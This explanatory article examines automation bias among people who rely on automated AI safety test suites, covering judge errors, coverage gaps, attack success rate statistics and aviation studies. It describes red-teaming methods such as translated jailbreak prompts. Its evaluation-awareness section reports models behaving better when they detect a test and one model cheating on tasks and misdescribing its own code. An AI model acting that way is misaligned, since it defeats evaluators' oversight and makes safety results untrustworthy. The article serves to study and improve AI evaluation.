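# Automation bias among evaluators who rely on automated AI safety test suites

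## What are automated AI safety test suites, and what is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output in place of one's own search and checking. Psychologists began studying it in aviation, as flight computers took over navigation and fault detection, and researchers have since looked for it in medicine and other fields where people work with decision software. It may also affect the newer work of judging whether AI models are safe. Evaluators, both at the companies that build the models and at outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, increasingly depend on test suites, which run a set of tests on a model, grade its replies and report scores.

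When a suite reports no serious failure (a clean pass), an evaluator can keep looking for problems or stop. Stopping is sometimes right, but it is a mistake when the suite has missed something a person would have found. There is little direct evidence on whether relying on suites makes that mistake more common. Most of what researchers know about automation bias comes from studies of pilots, clinicians, financial auditors and programmers, so how well it applies to evaluators depends on how closely their work resembles those jobs.

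### From a test prompt to a score

Suppose a bank is about to put a chatbot on its website, and an evaluator has to find out whether a fraudster could get it to write phishing emails. The harness, which is the program that runs the suite, starts with an attack, a prompt meant to draw out the forbidden behaviour. It can take the attack from a stored list or have another AI model write one. Using software to search for inputs that make a model misbehave is called automated red-teaming. The harness sends the prompt to the chatbot and records the reply. A judge then labels the reply 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Some judges are simple rules, such as a search for the word "sorry"; others are language models with a written marking scheme. After hundreds or thousands of attempts, the harness averages the labels, and the evaluator reads the average before advising on whether to release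 the chatbot.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, describe this sequence as the common structure of Garak, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, three tools for testing language models. The average is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, M(x_i))$$

N is the number of attempts, $x_i$ is the i-th attack prompt, $M(x_i)$ is the model's reply, and J is the judge, which scores each pair of prompt and reply as 0 or 1.

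Suppose a suite sends a chatbot ten prompts, and its automated judge returns 1 (the attack succeeded) for prompts 3 and 8 and 0 for the rest. The reported attack success rate (ASR) is 2/10, or 20%. But prompt 6 asked for a phishing email "for staff training", and the chatbot began with "Sorry, fraud is a serious matter", added a paragraph of warnings and then wrote the email. A judge that searches for "sorry" counts that reply as a refusal. A person reading the ten replies would count three successes, so the true rate is 30%. If the judge had also wrongly flagged a harmless reply to prompt 2, the two errors would have canceled out and the suite would have reported the correct rate, but its list of failures would have included one false alarm and missed one real failure.

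*Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), an account of PyRIT's development at Microsoft, reports that the tool's first judges searched for "Sorry" to spot refusals, as in this example. The language-model judges that followed were better but still missed some harmful content hidden behind disclaimers and polite wording.

The formula includes the judge, J, as well as the model, M, so a different judge can produce a different score from the same replies. The score also depends on the prompts. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, point out that attacks on a banking chatbot should concern banking, since the rate may otherwise mislead, and that the rate can change from one session to the next. Erez and colleagues observe that people nonetheless often read the rate as a measure of how secure a system is, and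 it influences decisions about deployment.

### What the tools automate and what they leave to people

Fixed benchmarks, such as HarmBench and SafetyBench, are the least automated kind of test suite. Each is a set list of test items with a scoring method. Every model is tested on the same items, so an evaluator can compare the results, but someone still has to decide whether the items resemble the way people will use the model. Srivastava and colleagues report that JailBench, a Chinese-language benchmark, uncovered weaknesses that English-centred datasets had missed. This is an example of a coverage gap, the difference between the failures a suite tests for and those that can occur in use.

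Vulnerability scanners bundle many such lists and run them with one command. Garak is a free scanner from NVIDIA, now at version 0.18.0. It has more than 190 probes, each a set of prompts that targets one weakness. Its "detectors" are judges in the sense above. Erez and colleagues classed 82% of the judges in the earlier version 0.13.2 as rule-based. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* explains that, by default, the program runs every active probe, collects five replies to each prompt and prints a line for each pairing of probe and detector. A line ending in 840/840 means all 840 replies passed. Garak also saves a full report, with every prompt, reply and score, and a much shorter "hit log" of the attempts a detector flagged.

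An evaluator can reduce all this to one score between 1.0 and 5.0, where higher is better. Garak grades the result for each probe and detector from 1 to 5, takes the harmonic mean of the grades within each of the two most important tiers of probes, and counts the top tier double. It leaves lower tiers out of the score. Suppose a model earns nine grades of 5 and a single 1 in the top tier, and straight 5s in the next. The harmonic mean of the top tier is 10 ÷ (9/5 + 1), about 3.57, and the final score is 4.0. That score looks respectable even though the model got the lowest possible grade on one of the most important tests. Garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that relying on the number instead of the run report "is a security risk - without exceptions". Garak's *FAQ* says that the results are not scientifically valid and warns against comparing scores from different probes.

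PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI Red Team, has some of the same functions. The current release, 1.2.1, combines a command-line scanner, attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation, and an interface for attacking a model by hand. In a multi-turn attack, a label of "true" from the judge ends the attack at once, as Song notes, so a mistaken "true" can stop the search before it has found anything.

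Auditing agents are the most automated kind of suite. In Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, the evaluator supplies a "seed", a paragraph describing a situation to explore. An AI auditor model then invents a user, drafts the target model's instructions and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns, backtracking to try another approach when the target resists. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of several dimensions, such as sycophancy, and justifies each score in writing by citing particular messages. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 built-in seeds and 38 dimensions, so a full default run can produce about 5,000 turns of conversation and more than 6,400 scores. The justifications make each score easier to check, but they may also make evaluators more willing to accept it unchecked.

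Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. Version 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic passed development to an independent nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The evaluator still has to choose the seeds and dimensions, read transcripts and decide what the scores mean for the model's release. NVIDIA also uses human judgment alongside its scanner, and in a post for developers it calls human red-teaming a critical part of its own release decisions.

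### Automation bias, its two errors and complacency

Automation bias is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes this formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. A heuristic is a mental short cut, and this one often works because automated aids are usually right. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on their joint research, Mosier's collaborator Skitka divided the resulting mistakes into two types.

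An omission error occurs when an evaluator misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. The bank's suite sends only single messages in English, and the chatbot passes every test. The evaluator never tries Spanish or a long conversation, so never finds out that the chatbot's safeguards fail after the twentieth message.

A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output despite evidence against it. For example, an evaluator has a transcript in which a chatbot wrote a phishing email, but recommends release because the suite scored the reply as safe. The UK Post Office case also involved commission errors. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, while users accepted its errors despite substantial contrary evidence. Kahn et al. also argue that an organisation's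 procedures can build in the bias. A release form with a box for the suite's score but none for transcripts read would do this even if the person filling it in was paying attention.

These definitions fit evaluators imperfectly. In one of Skitka's flight simulations, participants knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the automated aid was not, so anyone who followed the aid against a gauge had clearly made an error. The closest equivalent for evaluators is the transcript, but two careful people may disagree about whether a reply in it is harmful. A missed failure also does not prove automation bias by itself, because the evaluator might have missed it without the suite. Experimenters address this by comparing people with and without the aid.

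Complacency is a related problem of monitoring. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a scale for measuring people's proneness to it, gives the usual conditions: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. For example, an evaluator who used to read fifty transcripts after each run might cut back to five after months without a surprise, with three other models waiting for review. If the judge often mislabels a new model's replies but those five transcripts happen to be fine, the evaluator will miss the errors. The backlog is relevant because a 2010 review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The condition that people check "less often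 than they should" is hard to apply to AI evaluation because it presupposes a standard for how many transcripts an evaluator ought to read.

### Four points at which a failure can be lost

A real model failure can go unnoticed before the release decision in four ways: the suite had no test for it, the test did not trigger it, the judge mislabelled it, or the judge flagged it and nobody followed up. A person's chances of catching the failure differ considerably between these cases.

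Rereading the results can't reveal a failure the suite never tested for. The evaluator has to compare the list of tests with the product's likely use and then try what is missing. The list is easy to get. Garak, for example, will print all its probes and mark the inactive ones, which a default scan skips. A person could catch many failures of this sort, but only by deciding to look when nothing in the output suggests a need to, and automation bias would make them less likely to do so.

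A test can also cover the right subject and still miss a failure, because the wording may be wrong or the attack may stop too early. The test may also run too few times. If a model gives in to a certain prompt once in a hundred replies, Garak's default of five replies has only about a 5% chance of showing it. An evaluator who rephrases the prompt, runs it many more times or continues the conversation will catch some of these failures. People and software will both miss others, particularly if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested.

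An evaluator can find replies the judge mislabelled by reading the saved results. Garak's hit log contains only flagged attempts, so harmful replies that the judge passed have to be found in the full report. In the ten-prompt example, reading four of the eight passed replies at random gives an even chance of finding the phishing email. In a run of many thousands of prompts, a small random sample will reveal a mistake the judge makes often but will probably miss one it made once. Song writes that Microsoft's team noticed its judges' errors in small experiments and live red-teaming, then spent months having people grade several hundred replies to measure those errors.

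A failure that the judge flagged correctly is the easiest kind to catch, and the software is hardest to blame if it is not acted on. Automation bias may still play a part. An evaluator who dismisses one bad result because the overall score is good has made something close to a commission error, except that the contrary evidence came from the same tool. If the evaluator dismissed the result because of a launch date instead, they may have understood it well, and more careful checking would not have changed the decision.

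## How can a test suite pass an unsafe model, and how much should a pass reassure?

Researchers have measured gaps in what test suites cover, errors by the suites' judges, and models' ability to recognise a test, but they did not observe evaluators reading the results. Their figures therefore show how much an evaluator who trusts a suite could miss, which may be more than evaluators actually miss.

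### Failures outside the list of tests

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, measured a coverage gap using only a laptop. Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model, Llama Guard, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Gaikwad excluded the 25 requests for copyrighted text from the results, since the model failed to produce song lyrics in Yoruba only because it wasn't fluent in the language. That left 75 requests in each language.

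The model gave no unsafe replies in English. In the other five languages it gave 35 in 375, or 9.3%, with the fewest in Tagalog (5 of 75) and the most in Swahili and Bengali (8 of 75 each). An evaluator who had run only the English requests would have seen the model pass. Of the 35 failures, 24 came from HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which include a passage of background material for the model to work from.

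Chance is an unlikely explanation. Gaikwad's statistical test gives a probability of 0.0013 of seeing such a difference if the true rates were equal. That test treats the 375 replies as unrelated, although they come from the same 75 requests. A stricter comparison also makes chance unlikely. Eight requests drew an unsafe reply in Swahili and a safe one in English, and none did the reverse. If language made no difference, all eight unsafe replies would be in Swahili about once in 256 tries.

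The translation and the grading are weaker. When Gaikwad kept only prompts on which two translation programs roughly agreed, the rate for each language moved by at most 2.4 percentage points. Gaikwad made no similar check on the judge, Llama Guard, and no Yoruba speaker read the six replies behind that language's 24% rate on contextual requests. Gaikwad regards the figures as a lower bound, because other researchers found that English-centred safety filters do even worse when people rewrite a prompt for a local setting instead of translating it. That follows only if the judge is sound, and if it tends to mark harmless Yoruba as unsafe, the real gap is smaller.

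Gaikwad compares the gap to older cases in cryptography and medicine. For about twenty years, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993 the computer scientist Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation, deployment mistakes or weak human procedures rather than flaws in the mathematics. Researchers from outside the original field later found attacks that recover a secret key by timing a device or measuring the current it draws.

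Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, resemble a test suite in that a clinician reads a number and decides whether to look further. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues reported that the device showed dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A doctor who trusted a normal reading in 1995 probably had no good reason to doubt it, but other researchers had documented the effect in 2005, so a doctor in 2015 could have known better. Whether reliance is reasonable depends partly on what the user could have found out about how the device was tested.

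Gaikwad concludes from these cases that automation cannot find harms missing from its specification, and that people from other backgrounds have to supply them. The experiment supports only part of this. The list of harms was the same in all six languages, and an automated pipeline found the failures in about two hours. An English-only run would miss them because nobody had decided to try other languages. Gaikwad says the stronger claim would be refuted if an automated attacker, given only an English-centred list, found local harms as often as people who know the place. The experiment did not include that comparison.

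Developers can fix such failures when they hear about them after release, and there is some sign that they do. Gaikwad notes that researchers in 2023 broke GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time with translated prompts, far above the 9.3% here, though the models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison. But fixes depend on reports, and the public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. A developer is likely to hear about a failure in Yoruba later than one in English, if at all.

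Tests can miss risks because of timing as well as language. Apollo Research reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, when the company may already have used earlier versions internally for months. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the arrangements around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. A suite that sends prompts to the model cannot test these arrangements.

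### Replies the judge gets wrong

Erez and colleagues measured how much Garak's scores depend on its judges. They ran 25 of the scanner's attack categories against three models, from Mistral, Cohere and OpenAI, and collected about 23,000 replies. Garak's judges labelled every reply. Grok-4.1, a language model, labelled the same replies using a general marking scheme, so any difference in labels came from the judges.

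In 22 of the 25 categories, the two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of replies, the threshold the researchers had chosen. In six categories, they differed on more than half. They differed most, on 97% of replies, in the Misleading category, which tests whether the model can be led to support false claims. Garak's score for that category therefore depended almost entirely on which judge an evaluator used.

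To help determine which was wrong when Garak's judges and Grok disagreed, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the other labels. Garak's judges matched GPT-5.2 72% of the time, and Grok matched it 89% of the time. The study reports these figures as accuracy, but they measure agreement with another AI model. One of the researchers also labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. That supports relying on GPT-5.2's labels overall, but 200 replies across 25 categories are too few to show how well it did in any one category.

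Agreement with the referee also varied widely by category, which the averages don't show. Garak's judge for requests to write malware matched the referee only 21% of the time, and its judge for the Misleading category did so only 2% of the time. Yet in four categories Garak's simple rules did better than Grok, so an evaluator would be wrong to assume that a language model is always the better judge.

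When a model passes, it matters whether the test suite's errors are false alarms or missed failures. Accuracy counts both together. The paper opens with a false alarm, in which a keyword rule marked a refusal as a successful attack. Such errors make a safe model look unsafe. The study establishes that Garak's scores are unreliable, but its accuracy figures don't measure how many harmful replies Garak missed.

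According to the paper's abstract, reported scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, and several categories in the results have ranges above 20 points. These ranges are worst cases. The researchers added the full share of replies on which a judge disagreed with the referee to the score, and subtracted it in the same way, whereas real errors partly cancel out. However, the ranges are for Grok, the more accurate judge.

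Much of the problem is cheap to fix. Replacing Garak's few worst judges with Grok raised accuracy from 72% to about 82% and added 15 cents to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing all the judges added $5.25.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Evaluators often use the attack success rate to compare models or successive versions of the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such comparisons mean little. A comparison is meaningful only if both rates accurately estimate the same quantity.

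One of their examples is a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers behind the 89% had collected 392 replies to each harmful request and picked the most promising one to judge. For the rival method they had collected one reply. If a model gives in to a request 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

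so the method with more tries would look far better even if it added nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 requests to a version of Llama 2, with no attack technique at all. They asked each one 50 times, at a setting that made the replies highly varied, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. Another team had reported 31% for the same requests and model with a single try. The two teams used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

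This matters for a release decision because a test suite may measure how often single attempts succeed, while a criminal can keep trying until one does. A bank's chatbot could have a low failure rate on single attempts and still write a phishing email for a fraudster on the fortieth.

Even when two rates count the same thing, the judge can distort the comparison. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Then the rate the suite reports will on average be

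$$\text{expected ASR} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

The paper describes two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that correctly classifies about 80% of the replies from each. The suite could still report failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if, for example, the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% from the second. The reported difference comes only from how the judge handles each system's style of reply. In a real case, both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often misread Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

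The same formula applies to a clean pass. Suppose the bank's chatbot gives a harmful reply to 1% of prompts, and the suite sends 200 prompts. With a perfect judge, the chance that the suite flags nothing is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the judge misses half of the harmful replies, the rate of flagged replies falls to 0.5% and the chance of a clean pass rises to about 37%, but the result looks the same to the evaluator.

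Some test prompts are also not harmful. One widely cited set of 160 "harmful" requests includes requests for tips on using adult dating apps and an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found only one where complying would clearly violate it. Counting answers to harmless prompts as unsafe again makes a model look worse than it is.

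Their criticism applies to rates, and they say that red-teaming can be useful without producing one. A transcript of a chatbot writing a phishing email is good evidence that it can do so, whatever the other 1,999 attempts produced, while a low rate is weaker evidence that it cannot.

### Models that recognise the test

Longer lists and better judges help less if the model behaves differently when someone is testing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, when considering whether results from its fixed tests hold outside them. The company also monitors its models during training and use, and runs adversarial audits. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level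 of American models in a few months.

Anthropic has published figures on evaluation awareness in its own models, using a method described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. An evaluator who knows the 43% figure therefore still does not know whether to think better or worse of the model.

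The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, so a suite may sometimes fail a model because the model misunderstood the test.

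In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports the reverse from a small experiment on an Anthropic model. Given a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line said the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days and used one deliberately obvious trap, very tentative. The added line also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the result does not directly contradict OpenAI's.

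The same post shows how a clean result can mislead. On the author's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the environments, and the author wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. When the judge flagged some runs, the model's explanations were so plausible that the author at first suspected a bug in the judge. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws that nobody had planted to test it.

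Making tests more lifelike is difficult. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave Petri's AI auditor a tool for writing prompts like those of real users. They had a language model compare each audit with a real conversation and pick the more realistic one. An undetectable audit would win half the time. With the tool, the opening message won 47% of comparisons, up from 23%, but the audits as a whole did not improve. The comparing model detected the scenarios' focus on harm and the conversations' overly neat stories. It also treated real conversations about harmful subjects as suspect, so a safety test's subject may be part of what makes it recognisable. The researchers tried only five scenarios, all about sycophancy.

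Evaluators can do less about a model that recognises the test than about a bad judge. If a chatbot refuses to write the phishing email because it has recognised the test, the judge correctly labels the reply a refusal, and reading every reply by hand would not help. The model's written reasoning sometimes reveals this, but *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum review of the subject, cites Anthropic's Mythos as a model that acted on its awareness with no trace in that reasoning.

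In at least one case, evaluators were not reassured by such a result. Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and gave the model's strong evaluation awareness as a reason they could not properly assess its alignment, according to a forum post by Ivanov that quotes the model's system card. This is the opposite of automation bias, but Apollo specialises in this problem, and an ordinary user of a scanner may not think of it.

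### What automated tests do better than people

It is still reasonable to use a suite, and to rely on it for the work it does well. A Garak scan in the study by Erez and colleagues covered up to 1,800 replies for about $15. A person who spent a minute on each of 1,800 replies would need 30 hours, and would probably judge them less well by the end.

Software is also good at finding attacks. Gaikwad argues against replacing human testers, but accepts that automated attackers found more vulnerabilities than people did, faster and more cheaply, on HarmBench and two other sets of challenges, Crucible and AIRTBench. Gaikwad cites, among other evidence, *The automation advantage in AI red teaming*, by Mulla and colleagues (2025). These comparisons count only problems on a set list, so a human tester who thought of a harm missing from the list would get no credit for it. But an evaluator who wants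 to know whether a chatbot resists a known kind of attack has good reason to trust the software's search over a colleague's.

Human testers have coverage gaps too. Gaikwad cites research on STAR, a framework for red-teaming, in which human testers caught the failures their backgrounds had prepared them to expect. If everyone on the bank's AI team speaks only English, switching off the suite and testing by hand will not uncover the chatbot's problems in Spanish.

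### How much risk a clean pass leaves

A made-up example shows how these limits combine. Suppose that, before testing, a new model has a 20% chance of having a serious failure. The suite tests for 60% of the serious failures that could occur, and it catches those failures 90% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that a faulty model has exactly one serious failure and that the suite never raises a false alarm.

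Out of 1,000 such models, 800 are sound and 200 have a serious failure. Of the 200 failures, 120 are of a kind the suite tests for. It catches 108 of these and misses 12. The other 80 lie outside the suite, so all 80 of those models pass. In total 892 models get a clean pass, and 92 of them are unsafe:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{12 + 80}{800 + 12 + 80} = \frac{92}{892} \approx 10.3\%$$

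The pass has halved the risk, which is useful, but an evaluator who forgets about coverage will think the risk has fallen much further. If the suite tested for everything, it would catch 180 of the 200 failures and miss 20, leaving a risk of 20/820, or 2.4%, less than a quarter of the true figure. Of the 92 unsafe models that passed, 80 (87%) have failures that the suite never tested for.

The result depends heavily on coverage. The other assumptions are the same in each row of the table.

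| Share of possible failures the suite tests for | Risk left after a clean pass | Share of that risk outside the suite |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.8% | 94% |
| 60% | 10.3% | 87% |
| 80% | 6.5% | 71% |
| 95% | 3.5% | 34% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 0% |

Improving the existing tests reduces the remaining risk much less than expanding coverage does. If the suite caught 99% of the failures it tests for instead of 90%, the risk would fall only from 10.3% to 9.2%. Raising coverage from 60% to 80% instead would reduce it from 10.3% to 6.5%.

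For the same reason, an evaluator with a free afternoon should usually spend it testing what the suite leaves out. For every 12 unsafe models with failures inside the suite's coverage, there are 80 with failures outside it. Rechecking what the suite covers is therefore the better choice only if it is at least seven times as likely to turn up any given failure. That is possible, because a list of saved transcripts is easier to work through than everything the suite leaves out.

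Evaluation awareness makes a clean pass less reassuring. If models recognise the tests often enough to halve the suite's catch rate, from 90% to 45%, the suite misses 66 of the 120 failures it tests for, and the risk after a clean pass rises to 15.4%. Only 55% of that risk comes from failures the suite doesn't test for. The rest comes from failures it tests for but misses, so the evaluator believes the model has passed those tests. More tests of the same kind may not reveal these failures.

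In practice, nobody knows what share of serious failures a suite tests for. An evaluator could estimate it roughly by listing serious failures that users or human testers have found in similar products and counting how many the suite would have tested for. If it had tests for 12 out of 20, 60% is a reasonable first guess. That is likely to be too high, since known failures are the ones people thought to look for or were able to report.

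### What zero failures in many trials can prove

A long run of tests without a failure seems to offer firmer ground. If a model fails at a true rate p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time comes from setting this equal to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

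By what statisticians call the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1%, which could still mean a thousand harmful replies for every million prompts.

The limit applies only to the kind of input in the sample. Gaikwad found no unsafe replies to 75 English requests, which gives an upper limit of 3/75, or 4%. The rate in the other five languages was 9.3%, more than twice that limit. The calculation was correct for English, but an evaluator would have been wrong to apply it to the chatbot's Swahili-speaking customers.

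The trials also have to be independent, and in many suites they are not. Garak collects five replies per prompt by default, so a result of 840/840 comes from only 168 prompts. If all 840 replies were independent, the result would put the failure rate below 0.36%. But if the wording of a prompt largely determines whether the model fails, the five replies to each prompt amount to little more than one observation, and the limit for new prompts is closer to 3/168, or 1.8%. A judge that misses half of the harmful replies would double that limit.

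### Telling automation bias from sensible reliance

Suppose two evaluators at the bank, Priya and Tom, see the same clean pass and both stop testing. Priya knows that the suite sends only single messages in English. She puts the remaining risk at about 10% and recommends a limited release, because the chatbot has no access to customers' accounts and a team will read its conversations for the first month. Tom puts the risk at 2.4%, because he has not considered that the suite might leave anything out. Both stopped at the same point, but only Tom's decision looks like automation bias. Even then, the suite caused his mistake only if he would have thought of Spanish or longer conversations had he not used it.

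A researcher studying automation bias can learn more from where evaluators stop searching after a pass than from how many stop, since a count alone cannot detect the bias. In the worked example, the chance that a model has a failure outside the suite is 8% before testing and 80/892, or about 9%, after a clean pass. It rises slightly because the pass has removed many of the models with other failures. An evaluator who rereads fewer transcripts from the English tests after a pass is saving time sensibly, but one who also drops a plan to try Spanish is treating the pass as evidence about the model's behavior in Spanish, which the suite never tested.

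The one reasonable argument for dropping the plan is that failures inside and outside the suite may be related in real models, whereas the example assumes they are independent. A developer who has trained a model carefully against English attacks may have been careful elsewhere, and some of that training may carry over. Gaikwad's data partly fit this, since more than 90% of the replies in the other five languages were safe. If the connection is strong, a clean pass does lower the risk outside the suite, and an evaluator can reasonably search there a little less. How much less depends on the model, and an evaluator can get a first estimate by running a few dozen of the same prompts in Spanish.

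## What do people overlook when an automated aid raises no alarm?

The best-known experiments on whether automated aids cause mistakes like Tom's used mammograms and simulated cockpits. When the aid raised no alarm, people with an aid usually missed more problems than people without one. The effect varies widely in size, though, and it was sometimes reasonable for people with an aid to check less.

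### Flight monitoring with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the standard comparison of people working with and without an automated aid in 1999. In her report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges entered a red zone. If the student did not react, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that it could make both kinds of error.

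Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Both groups had the same gauges, map and joystick task, so a general lack of vigilance can't explain the difference.

But the aid helped over the whole session. Every figure in the table below comes from the report except the "about 6", which is the total minus the other rows.

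| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, users gained about 11 correct responses and lost about 6. They would have done better without it only if errors on the twelve events it got wrong were more than 1.8 times as serious as other errors. The comparison is a little rough because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing an event for which the aid raised no alarm.

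The same arithmetic applies to test suites. A harmful reply does the same damage whether the software or the evaluator overlooked it. An evaluator could show automation bias and still find more failures with the suite than without it. That would be an improvement unless the failures the suite misses are worse than the ones it catches.

### Monitoring while a green light stays on

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether an aid's track record affects how closely people watch it. Twenty-four adults steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges for malfunctions. When the software caught one, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, much as a test suite reports a pass. The participant then had ten seconds to notice that a gauge's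 pointer had shifted.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the software caught the same number in every block, 14 for half of them and 9 for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between 14 and 9. On average, the constant and alternating software missed the same number of malfunctions.

Participants with the alternating software soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those with constant software caught far fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in every block after the first. When the researchers switched the monitoring software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the alternating group.

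The constant group did no better when the software missed seven malfunctions per block than when it missed two. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real difference. But the result suggests that people can become inattentive when software performs consistently, even if it performs poorly.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments in which a total of 40 people watched meters alongside monitoring software that sometimes failed. When watching the meters was their only task, people detected the software's failures very well, however reliable it was. They missed more of them when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

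This limits how far the result applies to evaluators. Someone who spends a day reading one model's transcripts has fewer competing tasks than these participants, and can reread a reply as often as necessary. An evaluator who is also writing the release report and answering the product team is closer to the participants' situation. The researchers had also told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the monitoring was automated. A manager who tells an evaluator that the suite covers jailbreaks is giving much the same instruction.

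### What professional pilots remembered

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots who used computerised cockpits at work through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

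When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues that one would expect in such a situation but had not been there. An evaluator who approved a model might similarly say, in good faith, that the transcripts had looked fine. A researcher studying evaluators should therefore record which transcripts they open instead of asking them later.

### Cancers the software left unmarked

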